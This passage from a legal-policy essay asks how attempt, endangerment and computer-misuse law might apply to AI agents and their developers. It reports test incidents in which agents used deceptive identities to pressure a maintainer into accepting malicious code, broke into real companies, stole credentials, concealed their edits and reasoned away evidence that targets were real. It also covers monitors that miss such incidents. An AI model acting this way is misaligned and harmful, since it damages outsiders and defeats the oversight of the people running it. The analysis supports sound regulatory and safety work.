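The Home Office left the details to regulations because it expects the technology and the list of testers to keep changing. It wanted the option of a criminal penalty in case an authorized tester ignored the safety conditions. The speaker who introduced the amendment in the Lords also promised "rigorous conditions" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

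Testers may investigate whether someone made or adapted a technology for producing forbidden material, and also whether anyone could use it that way. The Act therefore allows testing for this capability without making the capability itself an offense. A developer that finds it in its ordinary image model doesn't become a criminal by finding it, which removes one of the main reasons a company might have for not looking. But the Act doesn't require anyone to test, so a company that would rather not know can choose not to apply.

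The power also doesn't protect people without an authorization. An academic who finds a suspicious model online could plead that she was preventing crime, which is a defense under both sections. But she would have to prove it after prosecutors had charged her, and she would need separate defenses for any images she made. Ministers decide who gets an authorization, which carries the same risk of favoritism as any licensing scheme.

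The list of offenses for which ministers can create a testing defense includes section 72 but not section 99. The omission probably matters little to someone who only runs a nudification app to see what it does, because running it falls under the offense of creating the image, which is on the list. It could matter to a tester who retrains a model to see whether it can become a nudification tool. She would have to rely on the defenses of crime prevention or reasonable steps, unless ministers use their power to extend the list.

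### What is in force

The Act became law on April 29, 2026, and its parts start on different dates. Section 99 and the power to create testing defenses took effect on June 29, which Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) mistakenly gives as the start date for the whole Act. Section 72 and the new offense of possessing instructions were still not in force on August 25. Ministers in London choose the date for England and Wales, while the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities choose their own.

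The power to create a testing defense doesn't protect anyone until ministers use it to make regulations. Ideally, they would do so before section 72 takes effect, because a possession offense makes testing riskier, but the Act doesn't require that order.

People who already have a generator when section 72 starts will presumably have to delete it. The same Act's offenses of possessing certain kinds of pornography began in November 2026. IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* reports the Ministry of Justice's view that possession is a continuing act, so anyone still holding a banned image on the starting date could commit an offense. Applied to generators, that rule would cover a file downloaded years earlier. The rule is easier to defend for purpose-built generators than for a general-purpose model that later turns out to be dangerous, because people with a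 purpose-built generator usually know what they have.

Prosecutors can't use section 72 until it takes effect, and they can use section 99 only for conduct since June 29, so the higher courts have had little time to consider the reasonable-person test. The Home Office didn't publish its guidance for police on section 99, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), until October 15.

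A week earlier, the campaign group #NotYourPorn had submitted a *Super-complaint* with the Centre for Women's Justice and the law firm Leigh Day, alleging systemic failings in how police investigate image-based abuse. It draws on testimony from more than 100 survivors and on data from forces across England and Wales. The complaint concerns such abuse in general, so it isn't evidence about section 99 in particular. But the same forces will have to enforce the new offense, and a three-year maximum sentence will do little to deter suppliers of nudification apps if police don't investigate them.

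## Attempt and preparation: how far an AI agent must go

Britain's generator offenses let police act before anyone has made an image. The law of attempt likewise lets them act before most serious crimes are completed. An attempt requires intent to commit the crime, even where the completed crime requires only recklessness, and some conduct toward committing it. How much conduct is enough varies a good deal by jurisdiction.

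A behavioral line for AI agents also needs a rule on how far an agent must go to cross it. If the line forbids breaking into computers, a regulator has to decide whether an agent that tried and failed has crossed it. No court would convict the agent, but its developer might have to retrain or withdraw the model.

### Trying or only getting ready

Charles Rizzo and three other men, two of them armed, drove around New York looking for a man they expected to be carrying a company's payroll. The police arrested them while they were still searching. In *People v. Rizzo* (1927), the New York Court of Appeals overturned Rizzo's conviction for attempted robbery, though Judge Crane praised the police for preventing a serious crime. Under the dangerous proximity test, a defendant must come so close to the crime that he would very probably have committed it without interference, and Rizzo hadn't found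 the man he planned to rob. Crane compared the gang with burglars whom police catch while they are still looking for the building.

Under the *Model Penal Code*, the gang would probably have been guilty. Section 5.01, which Open Casebook reprints, requires a "substantial step" in a course of conduct that the defendant planned to end in the crime. The step must be "strongly corroborative of the actor's criminal purpose". The section gives seven examples:

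- lying in wait for the victim, searching for him or following him
- luring him to the scene
- scouting the scene
- unlawfully entering the place where the crime is to happen
- having materials designed for the crime, or for which the defendant has no lawful use
- having, collecting or making materials near the scene without a lawful purpose
- getting an innocent person to carry out part of the crime

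No step on the list is automatically an attempt, but if one strongly corroborates the defendant's purpose, the judge can't dismiss it as too slight. A treatise chapter, *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code*, explains that someone who acts on a criminal plan is dangerous enough to justify intervention even when the crime is some way off. Unlike the dangerous proximity test, which depends mostly on what the defendant still had to do, the substantial step test depends on what he had already done.

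England's Criminal Attempts Act 1981 requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory" to the crime, and the courts have sometimes read this narrowly. In *R v Campbell* (1991), police arrested a man about a yard from the door of a post office. He had an imitation gun and a threatening note. The Court of Appeal overturned his conviction for attempted robbery because he hadn't gone in. In *R v Geddes* (1996), a man with no business at a school entered the boys' toilets, and police later found his rucksack, which held a large knife, rope and tape. The court asked whether he had actually tried to imprison a child or had only got ready to. It had little doubt about his intentions, but it overturned his conviction because he hadn't approached any pupil.

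For terrorism, Parliament has made criminal liability begin much earlier. Under section 5 of the Terrorism Act 2006, a person who intends to commit terrorism, or to help someone else commit it, is guilty as soon as he does anything to prepare, and can be sentenced to life in prison. Buying a plane ticket can be enough, even if he hasn't chosen a target. Because the act itself may be ordinary, the prosecution's case depends almost entirely on proving what he intended.

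### Impossible crimes and changes of mind

A person can be convicted of attempting a crime he had no chance of completing. In *R v Shivpuri* (1986), the defendant had a powder he believed was an illegal drug. It was harmless vegetable matter, but the House of Lords upheld his conviction for an attempted drug offense. Connecticut's attempt statute (reproduced on FindLaw) also judges a defendant by the circumstances "as he believes them to be".

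This principle can also help a defendant who wrongly believes that he has permission. It gives an odd result for AI agents. An agent has attempted a crime if it attacks a simulated hospital that it believes is real, but may not have attempted one if it attacks a real hospital that it believes is simulated.

English judges have disagreed about whether someone who isn't sure of the facts can be guilty of an attempt. In *R v Khan* (1990), the Court of Appeal held that a man can be guilty of attempted rape if he is reckless about whether the woman consents. In *R v Pace* (2014), the same court overturned the convictions of two scrap-metal dealers because suspecting that metal was stolen wasn't enough for an attempt. An AI agent that suspected its target was real and carried on would be much more likely to be guilty of an attempt under *Khan* than under *Pace*.

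Under the *Model Penal Code*, someone who gives up a crime has a defense if his change of mind was voluntary and complete. It isn't voluntary if he stops because the crime has become harder or the police are more likely to catch him, and it isn't complete if he is only waiting for a better moment or another victim. English law has no such defense once the conduct is more than merely preparatory, though stopping may reduce the sentence.

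### A log with a refused password

Suppose an employer tells an AI agent to summarize a file that the agent isn't authorized to open. The agent finds the file's location, opens the login page, finds a colleague's password in a shared note and enters it, but the system refuses the login. In the table, the agent counts as a human employee and the crime is opening the file without permission, although under some computer-crime laws the refused login is itself the complete offense.

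| Step | Dangerous proximity | Substantial step | More than merely preparatory | Preparation offense like section 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the file's location | No | No | No | Yes, if it already intends to open the file |
| Opens the login page | No | Probably not | No | Yes, if it already intends to open the file |
| Finds the password | Arguable | Yes, if it went looking for a password to use | Probably not | Yes, if it went looking for a password to use |
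| Enters the password | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An honest employee might locate the file and open the login page to find out whom to ask for access, so these steps don't strongly corroborate a plan to break in. Searching the company's notes for a colleague's password is much harder to explain. But if the password turned up while the agent was looking for the file's owner, seeing it is very weak evidence of such a plan.

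In English law, an agent that has found the password resembles Geddes with his rope, because it has equipped itself but has not yet tried to get in. A prosecutor could argue that the agent is already dangerously close, and closer than Rizzo ever got, because it knows where the file is and needs only one more step.

The refused login is still an attempt, because the agent entered a password to gain access. Stopping afterward is no defense, because in England it comes too late, and under the *Model Penal Code* stopping because a password failed isn't voluntary. The agent would have a good defense if it had found the password, left it alone and asked its employer for access.

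The earlier a rule applies, the more harmless agents it interrupts. Suppose 10,000 agents get this task. Of these, 6,000 locate the file, 3,000 open the login page, 40 search out a password, and 30 of those 40 enter it. A monitor that stops every agent when it locates the file interrupts 200 agents for each one that would have entered a password. The ratio falls to 100 if the monitor stops agents when they open the login page, and to about 1.3 if it stops them when they search out a password.

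On these invented numbers, a substantial step is the best point to block an agent. Waiting until the agent meets the English test would leave almost no time to act, since an agent can find a password and enter it within a second. But blocking an action is a much milder response than declaring that a model has crossed a red line, so a regulator could reserve that finding for agents that enter the password.

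### The UK institute's 122 runs

In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Incident Report*, which describes tests of seven models on security challenges in simulated networks. In ten of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%).

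In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project unrelated to the test. It researched the project's maintainers, created false identities, submitted the code and used those identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no harm from the agents' actions, which took place in late July 2026. Earlier in July, OpenAI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face.

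A person who did this, knowing that the project was real, would have met both the American and the English tests. Researching the maintainers as part of the plan looks like scouting the scene, and the false identities had no obvious lawful purpose. The agent went from getting ready to trying when it submitted the code. The dangerous proximity test is less certain, because the attack still needed someone else's approval. But a court would probably find it close enough, since AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

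This attempt failed because the maintainer refused, not because the agent abandoned it. After someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

It is much less clear that the agent intended to attack a real person. AISI had deliberately left internet access open and hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding the intended limits, although some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI couldn't say when the agent understood that its actions had real effects.

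### Persistence and repetition

An agent that finds a way around a refusal is unlikely to have made a simple mistake. But persistence alone isn't suspicious, because developers train agents to keep trying when a program crashes. It becomes suspicious when the agent is working around somebody's decision rather than a technical fault.

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's model in simulated security challenges, using the ten scenarios that had most often produced misconduct in early testing. The model took unsanctioned action against outsiders in 26 of 50 runs. Adding a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope reduced this to four of 49. Most of the misconduct therefore depended on vague instructions, but a clear instruction didn't stop all of it.

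In those scenarios the model also asked for permission in 82% of runs. The only reply was an automated message telling it to use its best judgment. The model treated this message as approval in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that it was automated. A person who asks for permission knows that he may need it, so the request is fairly good evidence against an innocent mistake.

Repeating an AI agent's run can show that an action wasn't a fluke, whereas nobody can rerun Geddes's visit to the school to see what he would have done next. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed AISI's July run from a particular point, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The ten original runs are weaker evidence because they weren't fully independent. One agent left behind accounts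 and instructions that later agents found and used.

Replays can also show that a model stopped by luck. In a separate incident, an internal research model at Anthropic broke into outside systems, realized that they were real and stopped. In most replays the model continued its attack, even though its stopping in the original run looks like a voluntary change of mind.

### Reading intent from written reasoning

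Many AI agents write out their reasoning before they act, and investigators can use it much as they would a suspect's diary. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* quotes the reasoning from AISI's most serious case. The agent initially ruled out an approach because it would cause real-world harm. Later, referring to the site that hosted the project's code, it wrote, "This is happening on real GitHub, so the consequences are genuine," and continued the attack.

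Such a note in a burglar's pocket would help a prosecutor prove intent. Clear proof of intent can also justify acting sooner. *§ 27.06 Actus Reus of Criminal Attempts*, another treatise chapter, notes that the clearer the proof, the less close the defendant needs to be to completing the crime. If the agent in the password log had written at the start that it would get into the file by any means, a monitor would have good reason to stop it before it reached the login page.

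A model can also be more candid in its written reasoning than in what it tells users. AISI tested models on work whose history already included reasoning about sabotage. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, continued the sabotage, it reasoned about doing so while presenting its work as benign. Two older models did this in 5–8% of such cases.

The main difficulty is that reasoning can also contain false excuses. During the July attack, Mythos 5 repeatedly described the maintainer as a character in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this was an honest mistake. They took a summary of the agent's progress from just before it submitted the code, inserted up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, and let the model continue in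 a simulation.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 statements. Yet with about four statements, it said more often than not, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would cause harm. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs. It often gave poor arguments that the maintainer was simulated, and the bad arguments all supported continuing. For example, it cited signs that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant, though many real programmers do. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they didn't have the training records to check.

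In July, Anthropic reported that its models had attacked real targets during its own tests because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, it admitted that its claims about what the models believed were too strong, because they were based only on the models' statements. When its researchers showed copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. Anthropic also found that a monitor that relied on written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning described the target as simulated.

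Investigators should therefore give more weight to an admission than to an excuse, as a jury might with a human suspect. If an agent writes that its target is real and attacks anyway, that is strong evidence. If it writes that the target is simulated, investigators have to compare the claim with what the agent could see. If it doesn't discuss harm at all, that proves little, since Järviniemi and colleagues found explicit reasoning about harm in only 11–57% of the runs in which a model attacked, depending on the model. Regulators should also be careful about penalizing developers for what their models write, because OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that a model trained not to write about cheating could learn to hide its plans and keep cheating.

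The best substitute for intent is probably to change the facts an agent sees and check whether it acts differently. Claude Opus 4.7, another Anthropic model, attacked a real company in one of Anthropic's tests. It recognized that the company was real but assumed the company was part of the task. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so it seems to have made a careless but genuine mistake. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This doesn't prove that it wanted to hurt anyone. Anthropic calls the behavior reckless, and recklessness about harm is normally not enough for an attempt.

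The reasons a model gives for stopping are useful too. In 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. But GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of practical obstacles, which wouldn't count as a voluntary change of mind under the *Model Penal Code*, so it might behave worse where an attack is easier. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because the model correctly wrote in 89% of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

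Three newer Anthropic models, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of runs or fewer. They stopped mostly because they judged an attack harmful or out of scope, which is better evidence of restraint. They were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect they were in an alignment test, so nobody can yet tell how much of the improvement would remain outside a test.

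## Endangerment offenses: punishing risk without harm

Endangerment offenses punish people for putting others at risk, even if they never wanted to hurt anyone and nobody got hurt. In *Criminalizing Endangerment*, the legal philosopher R. A. Duff contrasts endangering people with attacking them. Someone who shoots at an enemy and misses has failed, whereas a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone is probably relieved. The driver's wrong was caring too little about other people's safety. Careless AI developers resemble the drunk driver more than the gunman, so endangerment offenses fit them better than attempt offenses do.

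### Two drunk drivers in Germany

Suppose two men in Germany drive home from a bar, both too drunk to drive safely. One meets nobody on the road. The other swerves across the center line, and a cyclist escapes only by jumping into a ditch.

Under section 316 of the German Criminal Code, the first man faces up to a year in prison. This is an abstract endangerment offense, so he is guilty even though the road was empty, because drunk driving is generally dangerous. The second man faces up to five years under section 315c, a concrete endangerment offense. The prosecutor must prove that he endangered another person or someone else's valuable property. German courts look for a near miss, in which only luck prevented the harm.

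Both sections require that the driver was unfit to drive. The courts treat anyone with a blood alcohol level of about 0.11% or more as unfit and don't let the driver prove otherwise. Below that level, prosecutors need further evidence, such as weaving between lanes. A separate traffic rule sets a limit of 0.05%, but breaking it leads only to a fine and usually a short driving ban.

### Reckless endangerment in American law

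Section 211.2 of the *Model Penal Code* makes it a misdemeanor to recklessly do anything that "places or may place" another person in danger of death or serious injury. Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. *Recklessly endangering another person*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, uses the same wording and presumes recklessness and danger if someone knowingly points a gun at another person, even if he believed it wasn't loaded.

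The words "may place" mean that a prosecutor doesn't always have to show that someone was endangered. In *State v. Meier*, the North Dakota Supreme Court held that a person can be guilty under a similar statute if his conduct had the potential for harm, even if nobody was actually in danger. Suppose, for example, that a driver knowingly rounds a blind corner on the wrong side of the road, and the road beyond is empty. An observer on a hill would put the chance of a collision at zero, but the driver didn't know the road was empty. Such cases are difficult to explain if danger is treated simply as a probability. *The Ontological Problem of Risk and Endangerment in Criminal Law* (2011) argues that this approach can't account for most offenses modeled on section 211.2.

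A general endangerment offense saves the legislature from having to foresee every new danger. Hawaii once had separate laws on spreading disease, storing explosives in populated areas and releasing dangerous animals. The official commentary to *Reckless endangering in the second degree* in the Hawaii Revised Statutes explains that a general offense makes such laws unnecessary. Reckless endangering becomes a felony if the offender uses means known to be capable of widespread destruction. English law has only specific endangerment offenses.

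Even the American offense would not cover most computer intrusions, because it applies only to the risk of death or serious injury. An operator whose AI agent shut down a hospital's systems might be liable under section 211.2, but one whose agent copied a company's customer database would not.

### The driver who was safe anyway

A fixed blood alcohol limit goes further than section 316, because the prosecutor only has to prove a number. Take a driver with 0.09% alcohol in her blood in a country where the limit is 0.08%. Tests have shown that this amount doesn't impair her driving, and she knows it. Duff and Marshall (2015), in *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, point out that she neither creates nor takes an unreasonable risk. They think it misleading to call her offense endangerment of any kind, and they justify the limit by a different route:

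1. The state has good reason to regulate driving if that efficiently prevents harm.
2. Telling people to drive only when fit doesn't work well, because they disagree about what is safe and overrate their own skill. A fixed number gives clearer guidance and is easier to enforce.
3. The number will cover some people who would have been safe. An exception for anyone who can drive safely above it would tempt the overconfident to use it.
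4. If the rule serves the common good and its burdens are reasonable, citizens have a duty to obey it. Breaking it is therefore wrong, which gives the state a good reason, though not a conclusive one, to make it a crime.

On this account, the state should be honest with the safe driver that she must obey so that it can keep other people's driving safe, not because she is dangerous. It must also show that the burden on her in particular is reasonable. If she breaks the rule, having driven safely is no defense, because she is charged only with breaking the rule. Her sentence shouldn't assume that she was impaired unless the prosecutor has proved it.

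Duff and Marshall consider letting such drivers earn an exemption by passing a test. Somebody would have to pay for the test, and charging drivers would favor the rich. That objection is weaker for AI, where developers are few and mostly wealthy. The EU's AI Act already presumes that a model trained above its computing threshold poses systemic risk, but lets the developer argue that a particular model doesn't.

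The argument is most convincing when the penalty is mild. Germany's 0.05% blood-alcohol rule provides much of the benefit of a fixed limit without imprisoning drivers who break it.

### Choosing the number

The lower the limit, the more safe drivers it covers. Here is an invented example for one city on one night:

| Limit | Drivers over the limit | Of these, impaired | Share impaired |
|---|---|---|---|
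| 0.08% | 500 | 450 | 90% |
| 0.05% | 1,500 | 850 | 57% |
| 0.02% | 4,500 | 1,150 | 26% |

Husak would require that more than half of the people who commit an offense of risk cause harm or create an unjustified risk. On these numbers, a limit of 0.05% meets that requirement and Sweden's limit of 0.02% does not. But the 57% is an average, and only 400 of the 1,000 drivers added by lowering the limit from 0.08% to 0.05% are impaired. A legislature should look at this added group and consider how many of them will obey the lower limit.

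Scotland made this change on December 5, 2014, while England and Wales kept the limit of 0.08%. *An evaluation of the effects of lowering blood alcohol concentration limits* (Haghpanahan, Lewsey and colleagues, 2018) treated it as a natural experiment, using weekly accident counts from 2013 to 2016 adjusted for traffic, season and longer trends. The accident rate in Scotland after the change was 1.01 times the rate expected without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.94 to 1.08. Compared with England and Wales, Scotland's rate rose by 7%.

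The study could have missed a small benefit. Only about one accident in twenty in Britain involves a driver over the limit, and drivers between 0.05% and 0.08% presumably account for even fewer. But serious and fatal accidents didn't fall either, nor did single-vehicle accidents at night, when alcohol is more often to blame. *Stricter drink-drive limit has 'no effect' in reducing accidents* (Thompson, 2021) describes a second study that also found no effect. Weak enforcement may be the reason, according to the Institute of Alcohol Studies' *Driving the limit down* (2018).

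Results elsewhere look better, though they do not always last. Utah adopted the 0.05% blood alcohol limit at the end of 2018. According to the NTSB (2022), the federal safety board that had recommended the lower limit, Utah's fatal crash rate fell 19.8% from 2016 to 2019, while the rate in the rest of the United States fell 5.6%. But the *Report on Utah's 0.05 BAC Law* (2024) counts 26 alcohol-related fatal crashes in 2019, 60 in 2022 and 40 in 2023. The pandemic and a growing population make the later figures hard to interpret.

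The Scottish result suggests that debates about AI thresholds should cover enforcement as well as where to set the threshold. A legislature could cut a limit on training computation tenfold and achieve very little if nobody inspected the training runs.

### Three organizations and an unsealed test

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company checked 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a simulated machine and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding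 between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environments.

- Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target in four runs and found a real company with the same name. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data.
- Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model stole and used to get further in.
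- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before it stopped.

The headline of Chan (2026), *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, describes the models as having escaped confinement. Anthropic says none of them deliberately tried to escape, because the connection was already open. If so, people made the first mistake. To prevent it, Anthropic says, it or Irregular could have tested every route to the internet beforehand, watched the logs as the tests ran, and read the transcripts more thoroughly.

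Intrusions occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That total covers every run in which a model could have obtained internet access, and Anthropic doesn't say how many actually did. The rate among runs with a live connection could be much higher.

A law that punishes only harm could cover the six runs, since the models took data and credentials. It would not cover the other runs in which a model trained to attack computers had an open connection and happened not to use it. A rule like section 316 would cover those too, by forbidding anyone to run such a test without first checking that the environment is sealed. It would also be easier to enforce, because victims can't go to the police or sue over an intrusion they don't know about. The first intrusions happened in April, and when Anthropic contacted two of the organizations in late July, neither had noticed anything.

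It would be hard to convict Anthropic of recklessness over the open connection, because Anthropic says neither company knew about it. Negligence would be easier to prove, given the precautions the two companies missed.

### Which of a developer's acts endanger others?

Duff describes a patient with an infectious disease that visitors may catch. The patient endangers them only if he fails to do something he should, such as isolating himself. Similarly, a developer doesn't endanger anyone just by having a dangerous model, but may do so by failing to isolate it.

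Training a model on sealed servers poses little immediate risk to outsiders, apart from the risk that somebody steals the model. The risk is greater if the model practices on live systems during training. Internal use can be riskier than it sounds, because employees may give an agent passwords, an internet connection and a long task, and nobody outside the company can see what it does.

Releasing an AI model puts many more people at risk. If the developer publishes the weights, the risk lasts as long as copies exist, so a rule about publication has to apply beforehand.

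The case for an abstract ban is strongest for testing a model's hacking skills over a live connection. The model's task is to attack something, and developers often switch off the usual safeguards to see what it can do. An inspector can also check fairly easily whether the environment is sealed. But a complete ban would rule out realistic tests that need internet access, which the UK's AI Security Institute left open on purpose. A license with conditions, such as live monitoring and a written list of permitted targets, would probably be better.

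### An offense of reckless release

Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), published two days after OpenAI's disclosure, asks whether it should be a crime to negligently or recklessly release a system capable of causing real-world cyber harm. It does not draft such an offense. The London law firm sees a gap in Britain's Computer Misuse Act, because the Act's basic offense requires an intent to gain unauthorized access and OpenAI apparently had none.

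Section 3ZA of the Act, added in 2015, creates an endangerment offense. A person commits it if he does an unauthorized act to a computer, the act creates a significant risk of serious damage, and he intends that damage or is reckless about it. He must also know that the act is unauthorized. A developer that releases its own model from its own servers has done nothing unauthorized, so the offense does not cover the release.

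The proposal would be better worded as "operate or release," though, rather than only "release." The July intrusions by OpenAI and Anthropic models happened during testing, so a ban on reckless release would have missed the events that prompted it.

"Capable of causing cyber harm" is also too broad, because it describes any model that is good at programming and many ordinary security tools. Liability would then depend almost entirely on whether the developer was reckless, and so on whether the risk was justified. To decide that, a court would have to weigh the attacks a model makes possible against the flaws it helps defenders repair, which judges have little experience doing.

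Recklessness also depends on awareness, which gives a company a reason not to look for risks. The division of penalties suggested earlier for undiscovered capabilities would suit this offense too. Only people who knew they were creating a serious, unjustified risk to other people's computers would face prison, and companies that skipped specified precautions would face fines.

Proving awareness should now be easier. Mishcon de Reya suggests that the next company in OpenAI's position will find it harder to claim it couldn't have foreseen the consequences. A developer that ran hacking tests in August 2026 without checking the internet connection would have had a very weak excuse.

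### The "unreasonable risk" clauses

California and New York both came close to adopting a broader rule. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and New York's passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Each bill would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Both applied mainly to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations at a cost of over $100 million.

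| | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as first passed |
|---|---|---|
| Critical harm | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, for example from a weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from certain weapons or from a model acting alone in a way that would be a crime for a human |
| Uses outside the ban | Training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance | Development, evaluation and legal compliance |
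| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of the cost of the training computation, then 30% for later violations | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations |
| What happened to the clause | The governor vetoed the whole bill in September 2024 | Amendments in 2026 removed it |

These were civil rules, but they worked like endangerment offenses because a developer could break them before anyone was hurt. California's bill became milder after Anthropic and others objected to penalties before any harm. The final text reserved the largest penalties for violations that caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety, which moved the bill from something like section 316 toward something like section 315c.

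An "unreasonable risk" standard needs no numerical threshold, so a legislature doesn't have to guess which capabilities will be dangerous in three years. But developers can't tell what the standard permits. A one in 10,000 chance of $1 billion in damage is an expected loss of $100,000, which is tiny compared with the value of a popular model. The same chance of an epidemic that kills a million people is 100 expected deaths. Most people would probably call the second risk unreasonable, but nobody can measure that probability in either case.

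Courts can apply a vague standard like "dangerous" to driving because they can draw on what millions of careful drivers do. They would have less to draw on with AI, since there are only a few leading developers and their habits are still changing. Duff and Marshall discuss a similar problem with guns. If the law only required owners to take reasonable care not to make it too easy for others to do harm, people would have little idea what they had to do, so a prudent legislature writes specific rules about licenses and storage.

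Neither clause would have covered Anthropic's incidents, because the models were under evaluation and the known damage was far below $500 million. Someone might have argued under SB 1047 that a test with an unnoticed internet connection wasn't a "reasonable" evaluation, but the damage threshold would still have been a serious obstacle.

The clauses failed for reasons largely unrelated to how well they would have worked. Governor Newsom objected to the California bill's general approach and didn't single out this clause. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments brought it close to SB 53, California's transparency law from that year, and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Hochul presented the result as a shared benchmark for the two states. Technology companies had lobbied against the stricter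 text, and President Trump had signed an order against state AI laws the same month. It's hard to say which of these influenced the outcome most.

New York's amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like California's, it requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. This is a little like letting each driver choose an alcohol limit and fining those who exceed it. The public can see the limit, but a company can raise a limit it finds inconvenient, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

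## Unauthorized access: the difficulty of defining prohibited computer conduct

American judges have argued since the 1980s about what counts as breaking into a computer, even though it seems easier to define than taking an unreasonable risk. In 2026 they also had to decide who commits the break-in when an AI agent carries it out.

### The elements of the American offense

The broadest part of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA) applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, or exceeds authorized access, and thereby obtains information. It covers almost every computer connected to the internet. A first offense carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the offender acted for financial gain.

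Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that victims can also sue if they show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. The same words define the crime and the civil claim, so a judge who reads them broadly to help a company in a commercial dispute also makes more conduct criminal. American courts therefore apply the rule of lenity, which resolves ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor.

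The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intent to enter a computer, but not always intent to damage it. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from one computer to the next. He meant it to spread unnoticed, but it copied itself far too often and crashed machines at universities and military sites. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld his conviction, even though he had lost control of the program, because he had intended to enter those computers without authorization.

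### Passwords, public pages and canceled permission

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took about $5,000 to look up a license plate in a police database. He was entitled to use the database, but only for police work. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that he hadn't exceeded his authorized access. The Court called its test "gates-up-or-down": a person either can or cannot enter a system, or a particular area within it, and his reason for entering doesn't matter. The majority feared that otherwise an employee who read the news on a work computer against company policy would be a criminal.

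Justice Thomas dissented in *Van Buren*, arguing that a valet who may park a car may not take it for a joyride. An AI agent with a valid login to a hospital's patient database might likewise copy thousands of records unrelated to its task. Under the majority's ruling, that isn't hacking, so a red line modeled on the ruling would need a separate rule for misuse of legitimate access.

The Court also left open whether only technical barriers, such as passwords, count as gates, or whether contracts and policies do too.

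hiQ Labs, a data company, collected information from public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn told it to stop. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that scraping public data, which has no access barrier, is not access without authorization. However, Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

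A computer's owner can also revoke permission to access it. Power Ventures ran a website that gathered people's social media accounts in one place. Facebook users gave it permission to log in to their accounts, but Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its IP addresses. Power switched to other addresses and continued. The Ninth Circuit held in 2016 that after the letter, Power needed permission from both the users and Facebook. The court compared Power to a man who has the key to a friend's safe deposit box but carries a shotgun into the bank, and who has no right to return once the bank bans him, even though he still has his friend's key.

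### Section 1 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act

Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offense if he causes a computer to perform any function, intending to get access to a program or data and knowing that the access is unauthorized. He doesn't have to obtain any information or even get in, so a refused login can be enough. The maximum sentence is two years.

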